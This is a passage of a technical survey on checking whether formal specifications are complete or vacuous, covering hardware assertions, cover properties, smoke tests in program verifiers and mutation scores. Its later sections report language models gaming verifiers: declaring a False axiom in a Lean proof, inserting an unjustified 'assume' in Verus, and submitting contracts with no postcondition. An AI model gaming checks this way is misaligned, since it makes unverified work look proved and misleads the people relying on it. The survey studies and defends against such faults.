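Bormann developed the method at Siemens, Infineon and then OneSpin Solutions, which sold it as "gap-free verification". Siemens now sells it as *Questa Gap Free*. The thesis reports that experienced engineers completely verified 2,000 to 4,000 lines of circuit description per person-month on average, with a record of 8,000. It also reports that no further bugs were found in a module once it had passed the completeness check.

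In slides about the same work, Bormann says that becoming an expert may take two years and gives about 200,000 lines as the upper limit for a module. At the average rate, a module of that size would take one expert four to eight years.

The best-known application is TriCore2, a 32-bit processor for cars. It is a hard case because it can work on several instructions at once. According to Kunz, in *Formal Verification of Systems-on-Chip*, it has 853 instructions and a six-stage pipeline. An instruction is a natural choice of operation because it enters the pipeline and its effects appear a known number of steps later. Customers' published bug counts are for other chips. A press release on Design & Reuse quotes one customer who spent four person-weeks and found 15 more errors in a communication block that had already been well simulated. Another reported about 40% less total effort than on an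 earlier project that relied on simulation.

All of this evidence comes from the method's inventor, its vendor or its satisfied customers, and the 40% figure comes from comparing two different projects. I find the 15 errors the most convincing figure, since simulation of the same circuit had missed them. But the customer credits them to property checking in general, so they are weak evidence of what the completeness check adds.

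Bormann lists exceptions to the claim that no bugs turned up afterwards. A bug can still escape if the design and the properties reflect the same misreading of the requirements, if the assumptions about the inputs exclude cases that occur in use, or if a feature is missing from both the design and the specification.

People who use the method still describe it as laborious. *Gap-free Processor Verification by S2QED and Property Generation*, by Devarajegowda, Fadiheh and colleagues, lists manual effort and the need for expertise among the main obstacles to formally verifying processors, and proposes automating much of the work. In *Complete Formal Verification of a Family of Automotive DSPs*, Baranowski and Trunzer of Bosch generate properties from a semi-formal specification because complete specifications are hard to write and maintain for a processor with many variants.

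### Too much detail, and how to declare freedom

Another objection, besides the effort, is that a complete specification has to settle every output at every moment, so it may end up as a second description of the design. P2, P3 and P4 reject any arbiter that takes two steps to answer, although whoever wrote P1 may have left the timing open on purpose. Fisman and colleagues describe a trade-off between abstraction and detail, and place completeness analysis at one end of it. Practitioners complained to Bormann that the properties depend on the implementation, so changing the circuit usually means changing them too. Bormann concedes this, and says the extra work is small between successive versions of a design but grows when engineers replace part of it with something based on a different idea.

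The usual reply is that specification authors can declare which freedom is intentional. Claessen's analysis lets them mark cases where an output may remain open. Bormann's tool accepts conditions of the form "if g then determined(e)", which require the properties to fix e only when g holds. In the SDRAM example, the properties have to fix the address sent to the memory only when the circuit sends a command that uses an address. At other times the address can be anything, so designers can choose whatever saves power or area.

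The same kind of condition applies to inputs, where it makes the check stricter. If the data from the processor matter only during a write request, two input sequences that differ only in the data at other times count as equal, and their outputs must still agree. The definition becomes: if i ~ i′, Π(i, o) and Π(i′, o′), then o ~ o′, where ~ means "equal wherever it matters".

I think this answers most of the objection, but it has a drawback, which we can see in the arbiter example. Suppose we accept any grant within three steps of a request. We write one property that requires such a grant and another that forbids a grant if there was no request in the previous three steps. We then declare that grant may vary whenever there was a request in those three steps. The set is now complete, because the properties forbid a grant at all other times.

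If we delete the first property, the check still passes, because two acceptable output sequences can still differ only at moments where we said that differences don't matter. But an arbiter that never grants anything now satisfies the specification. The check cannot find missing properties in places where we declared an output free, so an engineer has to review those places by other means.

### Which parts of the design a proof used

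Many teams need only a rough idea of whether they have written enough properties, and a much less demanding measure can give them that. Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek proposed counting the parts of a design that a proof needs. Their measure uses the inductive validity core, which Todorov and colleagues compared with mutation.

The arbiter's one-bit circuit has two equations, one for the stored bit and one for grant, and a proof of P1 needs both. Without the first, the bit could stay 0 forever, and without the second, grant could stay false whatever the bit was. P1 alone therefore scores 100%, even though a circuit that grants constantly also satisfies it. Mutation coverage does reveal this gap, because the mutant with the bit fixed at 1 passes P1.

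Dropping an equation allows its signal to take any value, including the most harmful one, while a mutant tries a single replacement, under which the property may still hold. If a property holds without an equation, it also holds for every mutant of that equation. So if some mutant shows that an equation is covered, that equation belongs to every core, and the core-based score is never lower than the mutation score for the same equations. The two scores can differ widely, as they did for the cruise control function that Todorov and colleagues examined.

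A property may also have several cores. Suppose a design has two identical circuits for safety, each answering every request, and the property requires only that at least one of them does. Either circuit is enough for a proof, so a tool that computes one core will mark one circuit as covered and the other as uncovered, depending on how the solver searched. If a part counts as covered when it appears in any core, both circuits are covered, but if it must appear in every core, neither is. The same ambiguity arises in Namjoshi's definition of vacuity for "G p or G q", and here too the right answer depends on whether the redundancy is deliberate.

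Hardware tools offer measures of this kind, and some teams have used them to decide when to stop. *Fast Track Formal Verification Signoff* describes a control block where the tool had proved every property, at least up to some number of steps, and the proofs covered 100% of the logic. Most earlier projects would have stopped there, but this time the team went on to inject faults into the design.

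## Vacuous passes in hardware assertion languages and tools

Chip designers usually write properties as assertions, which both simulators and model checkers can evaluate, rather than as formulas such as P1. The two standard hardware languages for assertions are SystemVerilog, whose assertions are part of IEEE standard 1800, and PSL, which is described in Accellera's *Property Specification Language Reference Manual* (2003). *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 80% of projects that use assertions write them in SystemVerilog.

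Both languages have two arrows for "when this sequence occurs, that must follow". The tutorial site ASIC World gives the SystemVerilog forms as `sequence |-> property` and `sequence |=> property`. The sequence on the left, called the antecedent, may span several clock cycles. With `|->`, the property must hold from the cycle in which the sequence ends, and with `|=>`, from the next cycle. P3, which requires a grant one step after every request, becomes `req |=> grant`. The `|=>` arrow is the "triggers" operator from the work on regular vacuity.

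### When an attempt counts as vacuous

A tool starts a new attempt to evaluate an assertion at every clock cycle. If the antecedent does not match from that cycle, the attempt succeeds vacuously. In *Conditional Statement in Assertion Property*, Reuben asked other engineers why assertions kept passing in simulation although one of the signals in their antecedent never became true. The answer was that all the passes were vacuous.

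Under IEEE 1800, an attempt at an implication is non-vacuous if the antecedent matches and the resulting attempt at the consequent is also non-vacuous. In `start |=> (send |=> ack)`, if `start` is true and `send` is false one cycle later, the attempt is vacuous because the first antecedent matches but the second does not. The attempt is also vacuous if the property is written as `start ##1 send |=> ack`, where `##1` means "one cycle later".

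This definition applies to one attempt on one trace, whereas the earlier sections define vacuity for a formula and a whole model. Most attempts at a good assertion are vacuous, since most cycles have no request. The assertion is suspect only if every reachable attempt is vacuous. The standard's definition is also narrower, because it considers only whether antecedents match. In the arbiter that never receives a request, every attempt at P2, `!req |=> !grant`, is non-vacuous, although the antecedent has no effect on the result.

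Some antecedents cannot match in any design, such as a sequence that must last exactly one cycle and also exactly two. The standard restricts these "degenerate" sequences, which are a simple form of inherent vacuity. A proposal on systemverilog.us for the next edition would have tools accept some of them, perhaps with a warning, because the implication is then simply true and only wastes simulation time. Without a warning, a mistake in the antecedent can produce an assertion that never fails.

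Putting "not" in front of an implication turns its vacuous passes into failures. For example, a word-for-word translation of "it is not the case that a request leads to an acknowledgment" fails at the first cycle without a request, because the implication is vacuously true there and its negation is false.

### An assertion and its cover property

The usual check for a vacuous assertion is a cover property, a request to show that some situation can occur. The documentation from YosysHQ, the company behind the open-source Yosys tools, describes a cover as successful if some combination of inputs produces a trace with the required behaviour at least once. Here is P3 with a cover for its antecedent:

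```
a_grant: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) req |=> grant);
c_req:   cover  property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) req);
```

The first part of each line makes the tool evaluate the property at every rising edge of the clock, and the second makes it ignore attempts during a reset. Searching for a trace with a request amounts to trying to refute G(not req), which is the 1997 witness formula for P1. An engineer who also wants to see the grant can cover `req ##1 grant`, and the tool returns the interesting witness s0, s1, s2.

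The two results have to be read together:

| Assertion | Cover of its antecedent | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| proven | reached | The rule holds, and the situation it governs can occur. |
| proven | unreachable | The pass is vacuous, because the situation can never occur. |
| proven | undecided | The pass may or may not be vacuous. |
| counterexample | reached | The design, the assertion or an assumption is wrong. |

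It is easy to mistake an undecided cover for an unreachable one. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (Tran, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model repairs faulty designs. It accepts a repair only if the solver proves every assertion and reaches every cover. One design, an 8-bit counter, had a cover for the value 255. Reaching that value takes at least 256 cycles, more than the solver searched by default. The pipeline treated the missing trace as a sign of vacuity and sent the properties back to the model for rewriting. All five runs failed, even though the repaired counter was correct and the solver had proved its assertions.

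A cover gives no protection if the tool never reads the assertion. Engineers often keep assertions in a separate module and attach it to the design with a `bind` directive. Tran found that the built-in SystemVerilog reader of Yosys 0.61 silently discarded such modules, so the proof passed whatever the design did. A cover in the same module would have been discarded too. The error became clear when a faulty design passed with its assertions attached through `bind` but produced a counterexample with the same assertions placed inside the design. Running the tool on a design with a known bug is therefore a sensible first test of a new set-up.

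### Antecedents that stop halfway

An antecedent with several steps can fail to match at any step. Suppose an engineer wants the arbiter to answer a request that comes straight after a grant, and writes `req ##1 grant ##1 req |=> grant`. The arbiter satisfies this assertion only because it always returns to s0 after a grant, and there is no request in s0. Covers of `req` and `req ##1 grant` both succeed, but the full antecedent never matches.

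This is temporal antecedent failure, which Ben-David and colleagues defined in 2007 and developed in *Vacuity in practice* (2015). They detect it with the automaton that the model checker has already built to verify the property. In the example, such an automaton tracks whether the trace has shown the request, then the grant, then the second request. If the search never reaches the point after the second request, the antecedent never matches. The point where progress stops also helps explain the failure, which in this case happens because the second request never occurs.

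The method does not need an altered formula or an extra model-checking run for each part, and it avoids the exponential memory that general regular vacuity can require. Ben-David and colleagues measured a negligible increase in overall run time from detecting these failures and computing the reasons for them.

They gain this speed by checking for fewer kinds of vacuity. Like the standard's definition, temporal antecedent failure does not include P2's unnecessary antecedent in the broken arbiter. Ben-David and colleagues chose this restriction to leave out the vacuous passes that engineers do not regard as problems. In the researchers' experience, temporal antecedent failure always indicates a problem in the model, its environment or the property. That is plausible for assertions written for one design, but less so for a library of protocol rules reused on many designs, since some of the rules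 will concern features that a given design leaves out.

### What commercial tools check

Cadence's JasperGold, a commercial model checker, classifies each assertion as proven, refuted by a counterexample or undetermined. It can also check a cover property for each antecedent. *LASA* also describes JasperGold's three coverage measures, which are stimuli, checker and formal coverage. Checker coverage can be based on either the cone of influence or the proof core. An assertion's cone of influence is all the logic upstream of its signals, and the proof core is the part needed for the proof, much like the inductive validity core. Formal coverage combines stimuli and checker coverage.

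| Check | Method | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition cover | search for a trace that matches the antecedent | an assertion that never applies |
| Stimuli coverage | search for traces that exercise each statement, branch and signal | assumptions that exclude too much, or dead code |
| Cone-of-influence coverage | follow the circuit upstream from each assertion's signals | logic that no assertion could depend on |
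| Proof-core coverage | collect the logic that the proofs needed | logic that no proof relied on |
| Mutation | insert faults and verify or simulate again | faults that no assertion or test catches |

The two versions of checker coverage can differ greatly. In the arbiter's one-bit circuit, both equations influence grant, so the assertion "grant or not grant" has 100% cone-of-influence coverage. Its proof core is empty, however, because the assertion is true of any circuit. In a more realistic example from *AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an assertion that at most one bit of a signal is on may have a large cone but follow from just the last piece of logic before that signal.

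Stimuli coverage can expose an over-constrained environment. If someone assumes that req is always false, the tool reports that the circuitry for grants is never active. Repeating the search without the assumption shows whether the assumption or the design is the cause, because removing an assumption can only add traces. *Formal that "Floats" High* (2025) reports that more cover items became unreachable when its assertions for floating-point circuits had no reference model to compare with, and attributes this to insufficient constraints. That explanation is hard to accept, because if "unreachable" has its usual meaning, having too few constraints cannot make items unreachable.

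Certitude, a commercial mutation tool, checks simulation tests instead of proofs. It inserts faults and reruns the tests for each one to see whether any fail. Faults can go undetected because the checking code has its own vacuous passes. Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) found such a pass in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and describe it in *Verify the Verifier*. The code that checks the chip's pulse generator ignores any pulse with an unexpected period, so the tests still pass if a bug makes the period wrong.

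Teams use these reports together to decide when verification is finished. A design must pass its tests before it goes to the next stage, and often it must also meet coverage targets. *LASA* uses a threshold of 80% and requests more assertions until the design reaches it. Zheng and colleagues point out that no single measure can establish that verification is complete. The team that injected faults after its proofs had covered 100% of the logic applied the same principle.

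### How often language models write vacuous assertions

Since assertions take time and expertise to write, researchers now have language models draft them from a chip's documentation. The drafts often pass vacuously. Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, ran two existing frameworks, SANGAM and AssertionForge, on two designs and counted the vacuous assertions:

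| Design | Framework | Assertions | Vacuous | Formal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i2c | SANGAM | 245 | 72 (29%) | 86% |
| i2c | AssertionForge | 256 | 58 (23%) | 73% |
| GA_68 | SANGAM | 180 | 39 (22%) | 74% |
| GA_68 | AssertionForge | 224 | 75 (33%) | 70% |

Overall, 27% of the assertions were vacuous. SANGAM repeatedly revises its assertions using the model checker's output, and in a separate test on a serial port, 39% of its assertions were proved, against 11% for AssertionForge. But among the assertions counted here, 26% of SANGAM's were vacuous, barely less than AssertionForge's 28%. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because a search that mainly rewards provable assertions can favour weak or vacuous ones.

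Mali and Karfa attribute vacuous assertions to incorrect signal names. A model may take a signal name from the documentation that does not exist in the circuit, and an antecedent that uses it may never become true. They also say that vacuous assertions are the main reason the coverage figures are high. If so, using coverage as a target would be seriously flawed, but they give no figures with the vacuous assertions removed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

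*Verify the Verifier* supports the explanation about names. Its framework uses Claude Opus 5.5 to search passing simulations for behaviour that contradicts the documentation, then to write assertions about what it finds. Ordinary code discards any assertion that contains an unknown signal name. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues tested the framework on 68 versions of OpenTitan blocks, each with a one-line bug that all the existing tests had missed. An assertion counted as a success only if it failed on the buggy version and was proven on the original with its antecedent reached. Of the 167 assertions that went to the model checker, 71 met this standard, 86 were false on the original design, and 10 were undetermined, vacuous or true of both versions. At most 6% were therefore vacuous, though the designs and language models differ from Mali and Karfa's.

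The 71 assertions exposed 41 of the 68 bugs, while assertions written from the documentation and signal declarations alone exposed 11. In most of the blocks, the false assertions correctly stated a documented requirement that the original circuit does not meet. A team working on a new chip has no correct version to compare with, so an engineer would have to judge each failure.

*LASA* (2025) reports a lower vacuous share than Mali and Karfa. Its check discarded 20 of 377 properties (5%) across eight designs, but a language model decided which ones to discard. The framework gives the model nine theorems about vacuity as "rules" and asks whether each property satisfies them. Several of these theorems are about how much computation a check requires, so a property can't satisfy or violate them. The model also judges the properties before JasperGold checks them on the circuit, although vacuity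 depends on what the circuit can do. The 5% is therefore weak evidence of how often the properties were vacuous.

### Filtering the drafts with coverage and mutants

A set of assertions may constrain a design very little even if none of them is vacuous. Mali and Karfa had a model write assertions for a four-bit adder from two deliberately vague versions of its specification. The model checker proved all 15 assertions from the first version and all 8 from the second, but formal coverage was only 16% for the first set and 7.5% for the second.

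Wu and colleagues measured this gap on 83 designs with six models from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average results for coverage and for catching bugs. It wrote about 38 valid assertions per design from the specification alone, of which the model checker proved 21. The cone of influence of the proven assertions included 66% of the logic on average, but the proof core included only 23%. The assertions caught 12% of the inserted bugs, and combining the assertions from three runs raised this to 16%. Newer models may do better, but comparing the 66% with the 23% and 12% shows how much a cone-of-influence score can overstate how well assertions check a design.

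*LASA* reaches much higher proof-core coverage, between 80% and 92%, because it returns the uncovered parts to the model and asks for more assertions. Seven of its eight designs ended between 80% and 85%, as expected from a loop that stops at 80%. The assertions also found five bugs in a version of OpenTitan prepared for a bug-finding competition, but *LASA* does not measure what share of bugs the assertions would catch.

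Other frameworks use mutants to filter assertions. *AssertCoder* (2025) deletes every assertion that fails on no mutant, and gives the model details of the surviving mutants so that it can write better assertions. This removes many useless assertions, but it can also remove a sound one if no mutant breaks the behaviour it describes. In *AssertGen* (2025), the assertions for one communication block caught 31% of the mutants, while those of two earlier frameworks caught under 2%. For a hashing circuit, *AssertGen*'s assertions caught 15%, against 11% for the better of the earlier two. *AssertGen* argues that assertions do not need high mutation scores, because engineers usually write them for certain important properties.

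Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, set a minimum score of 85% instead. Each round tests the assertions on 20 mutants. If they catch fewer than 85% of the valid ones, the language model receives the survivors and strengthens the assertions. Six of seven designs reached 90–100%, four of them in the first round. The seventh, a memory controller, was stuck at 37% after four rounds. Many of its surviving mutants changed timing settings whose effects did not appear within the cycles the solver searched, so stronger assertions could not have caught them.

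## Contradictory assumptions in program verification

In deductive verification, a programmer writes a contract for each function, and a tool proves that the code meets it. The precondition states what callers must guarantee, and the postcondition states what the function guarantees in return. If the contract's assumptions contradict each other, the proof is vacuous, just as a hardware assertion passes vacuously when its antecedent never matches.

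To prove a function correct, the tool translates its code and contract into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying formulas about integers, arrays and similar data. The solver searches for values that satisfy all the assumptions and violate the postcondition. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such values exist, and the tool reports that the function is correct.

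Here is a function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Double(x: int) returns (r: int)
  requires x > 5
  requires x < 3
  ensures r == 42
{
  r := 2 * x;
}
```

The solver searches for an integer x that is greater than 5 and less than 3, and whose double is not 42. No integer satisfies the first two conditions, so the verification succeeds. It would also succeed with any other number in place of 42, or with "false" as the whole postcondition.

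Verifying a function's callers usually exposes a contradictory precondition, because the tool must prove the precondition at each call and no arguments satisfy it. But *No Smoke without Fire* (Blanchard, Correnson et al., 2024) points out that functions at the top of a program have no verified callers.

Postconditions are riskier when a function has no body. The verifier checks one function at a time, and at each call it assumes the postcondition of the function being called. If that function has a body, the verifier will also try to prove the postcondition, and will fail if it is impossible. It has nothing to prove for an external library or a function that nobody has written yet. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives the example of an unwritten search function whose contract promises an index strictly between `beg` and `end`. A caller searches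 the sequence [42, 43] with `beg` = 0 and `end` = 1. No integer lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the assumption after the call is false, and Dafny proves that the element found equals 45. The error is easy to miss when reading the contract because it can be satisfied when the indices are further apart.

### The smoke test

The standard defence is to try to prove something false:

1. The tool chooses points in the program, such as the start of a function or the point just after a call.
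2. At each point it adds the assertion "false".
3. It collects everything the verifier assumes on the way to that point, including preconditions, branch conditions, axioms and the postconditions of earlier calls. The solver looks for values that satisfy all of it.
4. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", it has proved "false". No execution that respects the annotations reaches the point, and the tool issues a warning.

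In `Double`, the test at the start of the function gives a warning. In the search example, the test at the start of the caller gives no warning but the test after the call does, which helps locate the fault.

The tool has to discard each inserted assertion after testing it. Verifiers normally assume an assertion in later proofs, and assuming "false" would make everything after that point provable.

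The same warning can result from contradictory assumptions or ordinary dead code. If a division function requires b > 0 but also contains a branch for b = 0, the test in that branch proves "false", even though the branch may be a deliberate safeguard. Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, lets the programmer silence the warning by marking the branch as intentionally dead.

The solver may also run out of time. If this happens on an ordinary proof goal, the tool reports the goal as unproved and an engineer looks at it. If it happens on a smoke test, the tool has no proof of "false" to report, so the test counts as passed. A weak solver therefore makes ordinary verification look worse and the smoke tests look better. Blanchard and his co-authors note that most smoke tests on complex industrial code end in a timeout, and they call the method a test because it can't show that the assumptions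 are consistent.

### Where four tools look

Dafny and other tools translate programs into Boogie, an intermediate language with a verifier of the same name. According to Debian's *boogie(1)* manual page, the verifier's smoke test inserts `assert false` "in some places" and tries to prove it. A separate option limits the time for each attempt.

Frama-C's deductive verifier, WP, places its tests more selectively, at the entry of each function and loop, after each call, and at the start of each branch. A sequence of plain assignments needs only one test, because either all of it is reachable or none of it is. Blanchard and colleagues describe WP's use at Thales on a JavaCard virtual machine, which runs applications on smart cards. The project had over 7,000 lines of C and more than 30,000 lines of specification. WP generated 2,350 smoke tests and proved "false" in 37 of them. The team traced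 all 37 to deliberate restrictions on the code under analysis, so none revealed an error in the final specification. The tests had been more useful early in the project, when the team was introducing those restrictions.

The smoke tests added about 20 minutes, or 8%, to a proof run of over four hours. With a limit of two seconds per test, the solver found six of the 37, and simpler analyses found the rest. With one second it found only one of the six, and raising the limit to three, five or ten seconds revealed nothing more. On other projects, smoke tests exposed contradictions in the axioms of WP's standard library, after which the developers replaced most of those axioms with proved statements.

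Dafny's own check detects contradictory assumptions without inserting anything into the program. To prove a goal, the solver shows that the assumptions and the negated goal contradict each other. It can then list the formulas it used to reach the contradiction, called an unsatisfiable core. If the core does not include the negated goal, the assumptions contradict each other on their own, and Dafny warns that it proved the goal "using contradictory assumptions". For `Double`, the core could consist of only x > 5 and x < 3.

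This method has no separate test that can time out, but it finds only contradictions that a proof uses. Suppose the postcondition of `Double` were r > 10. The solver could prove it from x > 5 without using x < 3, and Dafny would give no warning. A smoke test at the start of the function would still find the contradiction. The solver may also include the negated goal in a core that did not need it, since cores are not always minimal.

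Dafny also warns about assumptions that no proof used, and here it might report x < 3. The language's blog, Dafny (2023), illustrates this warning with a binary search whose precondition is that the array is sorted. If the only thing to prove is that every index stays within bounds, the proof doesn't need this precondition, and Dafny reports it as unnecessary. Deleting an assertion that Dafny reports as unnecessary sometimes makes a proof fail, because the solver was using terms in the assertion as a cue to apply a general fact.

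Tomb and Joshi, who work at Amazon, measured how the analysis affected verification on four Dafny code bases with about 22,800 proof goals. Total verification time rose by 20% to 73%, but the median goal took between 4% less time and 6% more, so a few very hard goals account for most of the increase. The analysis also raised the number of unproved goals from 6 to 28. They could compare it with Boogie's smoke test on only one project, where the smoke test took about 30% longer and produced 2,897 warnings, compared with 78 from the analysis. Only about 30 of those 78 concerned contradictions. They did not sort the smoke test's warnings, which refer to the translated Boogie code, so it is unclear how many were false alarms, though few developers would read all 2,897.

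The most serious finding was a contradiction in the background axioms that Dafny adds to every program. The contradiction concerned newly allocated objects and caused 69 of the 301 warnings for one cryptographic library. Nobody could have found it by reading the library's own contracts. Dafny's developers have since fixed it.

The Certora Prover verifies smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. Its users write rules that make assumptions with `require`, call the contract and assert something about the result. Certora's *Common Pitfalls*, an older page of the documentation, describes a vacuity check that tries to prove each rule a second time, with its assertions removed and a single `assert false` at the end. If this proof succeeds, the rule is vacuous. Users have to turn the check on. Certora's *Vacuity* warns that the tool otherwise marks a rule with contradictory requirements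 as verified.

Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives an example in which the requirements themselves are consistent. A rule deposits money, transfers it, and asserts that the recipient's balance is positive. Both calls use the same transaction data, including the amount of currency sent. The deposit fails unless this amount is positive, and the transfer fails unless it is zero. By default, the Prover ignores runs in which a call fails, so no run reaches the assertion.

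An optional advanced mode also looks for redundant requirements and for assertions whose "if" part is never true (antecedent failure). Certora recommends starting without this mode because some of the rules it flags are correct.

| Tool | Where it checks | Reported cost | If the solver gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boogie's smoke test | some points in the translated program | about 30% slower than Dafny's analysis on one project | no warning |
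| Frama-C's WP | entries of functions and loops, after calls, starts of branches | about 8% on the JavaCard virtual machine | the test counts as passed |
| Dafny | the solver's core for each finished proof | 20–73% in total, close to zero for the median goal | the goal itself stays unproved |
| Certora Prover | the end of each rule | a second proof of each rule | a halted check leaves the whole rule halted |

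### Code that annotations make unreachable

Before most of these implementations existed, Janota, Grigore and Moskal added such a check to ESC/Java2, a tool that checks Java programs against annotations (*Reachability Analysis for Annotated Code*, 2007). An execution that reaches a point also reaches every point that lies on all paths to it, so one successful query can show that several points are reachable. They used this to save solver calls.

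They ran the analysis on ESC/Java2's own front end, which has 217 classes and 1,890 methods. The analysis took about a third of the almost nine-hour running time. It found five contradictions in the specifications of Java's standard library. These contradictions mattered to everyone who used the tool, because it relies on the specifications in place of the library's code. ESC/Java2's existing handwritten tests for this kind of error had missed all five.

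Four other warnings came from the way ESC/Java2 handles loops. By default, it examines only runs in which a loop finishes within a fixed number of iterations, normally one. If a loop always runs ten times, the tool examines no run that gets past it, so it accepts even a division by zero after the loop. In nine cases, comments showed that the programmer already knew the code was unreachable, and only one case was ordinary dead code. Janota and colleagues could not identify the source of another twelve warnings. They suspected contradictions among the specifications of several related classes, which are hard to trace because no single annotation is wrong.

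Hoenicke, Leino and colleagues (2009), in *It's Doomed; We Can Prove It*, extended the question from reaching a point to getting past it. They call a program point doomed if every execution that passes through it fails an assertion or never ends. A short example in C comes from the project's web page, University of Freiburg's *Doomed Program Points*:

```
if (c) { p = NULL; }
*p = 5;
```

The assignment `p = NULL` is reachable, so a smoke test there finds nothing wrong. But any run that executes it crashes on the next line, so the assignment is doomed. To detect this, the tool uses the solver to check whether any run can execute the assignment and still end normally.

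An ordinary verifier would also flag `*p = 5`, but it flags every pointer it can't prove valid, even in correct functions whose callers guarantee validity. Hoenicke and colleagues wanted warnings that a programmer would never dismiss. Their prototype found all nine errors in a set of 14 small functions written to test null-pointer detectors, and raised no false alarms. FindBugs, a widely used tool, missed three of the errors. The prototype also detected a sorting function that always reads outside its array. These programs are tiny, so the results are weak evidence of how many doomed points large systems contain, and the method deliberately ignores errors that occur on only some runs.

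### Proofs written by language models

Language models now write many contracts and proofs, some of which verify for the wrong reason. Lahiri (2026) reports in *Intent Formalization* that automated checks of a set of Dafny specifications found two that copying errors had made inconsistent. Human reviewers had labelled the set without noticing the inconsistencies.

Several recent cases come from Lean, a proof assistant in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof but not whether the hypotheses can be satisfied. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of Lean problems used to test automated provers. One problem had the hypothesis that a sequence had no period shorter than N, but a shorter period trivially existed under the formal definition. The hypotheses were therefore contradictory, and a prover could solve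 the problem without doing the intended mathematics. The audit mechanically certified 398 faults across 13 versions of the collections, which contain about 10,000 problems. That number includes false statements and unsound axioms as well as vacuous theorems, and it counts some problems more than once because the versions overlap.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found the same fault while using language models to translate a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. For a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, one model translated the Lean version back into English, and a second model judged the result faithful to the source. A later review of the proof showed that two hypotheses contradicted each other, one about the order of the zeros and one about the list of zeros being complete.

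One check for contradictory hypotheses replaces the goal of each finished theorem with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the original goal. This check is close to Dafny's test for a missing goal, and it can miss a contradiction for a similar reason. A proof may contain a step that fits only the original goal, and then the proof stops compiling even though the hypotheses are contradictory.

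A model can also add the false assumption itself. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists patterns of cheating in Lean proofs. In one, the proof of a problem from the 2025 Putnam mathematics competition declares an axiom that states "False" and derives the theorem from it. Lean can print the axioms a proof depends on, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that every evaluation check this list.

A smoke test would catch that axiom, but it would miss a subtler pattern in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026). A model had to use Verus, a verifier for Rust, to prove a function that checks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The model wrote the loop but, instead of proving what the loop had established, inserted an `assume` statement that every number was below the threshold. That statement is true at that point and contradicts nothing, so "false" remains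 unprovable. The remedy is to search the program for `assume` and similar keywords before and after the model edits it, and to reject any additions.

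## Measuring how much program contracts constrain the code

A contract can be free of contradictions and still guarantee nothing. The extreme case is the postcondition "true", which every output satisfies, so the verifier accepts any function that finishes without an unsafe operation. A smoke test gives no warning because the assumptions are consistent. The omission shows up only if the tool also verifies a caller that relies on the missing guarantee.

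A programmer has little reason to write such a contract by hand, but a language model can satisfy the instruction "make it verify" with one. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) collected contracts for 782 Java methods from six language models and two older tools, and checked them with OpenJML, a verifier for annotated Java. Of the 14,936 contracts that verified, 22.7% had no postcondition. For one combination of model and prompt, all 255 accepted results were the original program with no annotations. In another 5.6% of the accepted cases, the code differed from the original. A different shortcut is possible when one model writes the contract and another writes the code, because the code may simply call the predicate that defines the contract. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) audits for this shortcut.

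### What a mutation score measures

Mutation works as it does for hardware, except that mutants are checked against a contract instead of properties. Much of this literature calls the share of mutants that a contract rejects the contract's "completeness".

Misu and colleagues apply it to a contract that a language model wrote for `changeCase`, a function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged:

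```
requires c >= 'A' && c <= 'z';
ensures (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z') ==> (\result >= 'A' && \result <= 'Z');
```

The postcondition is too weak. For a lowercase letter it requires only some capital letter, so a function that always returned Q would satisfy it, and for every other input it allows any result. The precondition is too strong, since it excludes characters such as + and ~ that the function handles correctly. OpenJML accepts the contract. On 33 mutants, it and three alternatives score as follows:

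| Contract | Mutants that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|
| empty (`ensures true`) | 3 | 0.09 |
| the model's contract | 12 | 0.36 |
| the model's contract without its precondition | 13 | 0.39 |
| exact postcondition for every branch | 31 | 0.94 |

The empty contract scores above zero because OpenJML checks more than the postcondition. It also has to prove that the code is safe, and for three mutants it can't prove that a value stays in range. The score counts every failed verification as a success for the contract, whatever the reason. The rise from 0.36 to 0.39 has the same cause. Without the precondition, one more mutant fails a range check, although the contract doesn't describe the function's results any better.

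The ranking is sensible, but whoever wrote the flawed contract learns little from its score of 0.36. The score does not show that one clause needs strengthening and the other weakening, or when to stop revising, since two of the mutants are equivalent to the original and even the exact contract can't reach 1. If a revision makes the postcondition false, the original function no longer verifies and the score is undefined. High averages can therefore mislead, because they leave out contracts that don't verify. One older model scored 100% on a benchmark where only 0.1% of its contracts verified.

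In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) generated 118,458 mutants of 794 existing Dafny programs, and a program's contracts rejected 82% of its mutants on average. One author spent eight hours examining 284 surviving mutants from 24 files. Of these, 77 pointed to five weak contracts, 157 were equivalent to the original program, and 50 were unclear. One of the weak contracts belongs to a function that should return the elements common to two arrays. It requires every returned element to be in both arrays, but does not require every common element to be returned, so a mutant that always returns an empty list verifies. Lahiri discusses the same contract, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong".

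Some surviving mutants change behaviour that the contract leaves open on purpose. *SWE-Proof* (2026) therefore requires its contracts to reject 80% of mutants, on the grounds that a contract that rejected every mutant would accept only one implementation.

### Four scores instead of one

Misu and colleagues' own method changes inputs and outputs instead of code. It replaces the function's body with a stub that fixes one input and one output, and asks OpenJML whether the contract allows the pair. This gives four scores:

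| Score | What the verifier checks | What a low score indicates |
|---|---|---|
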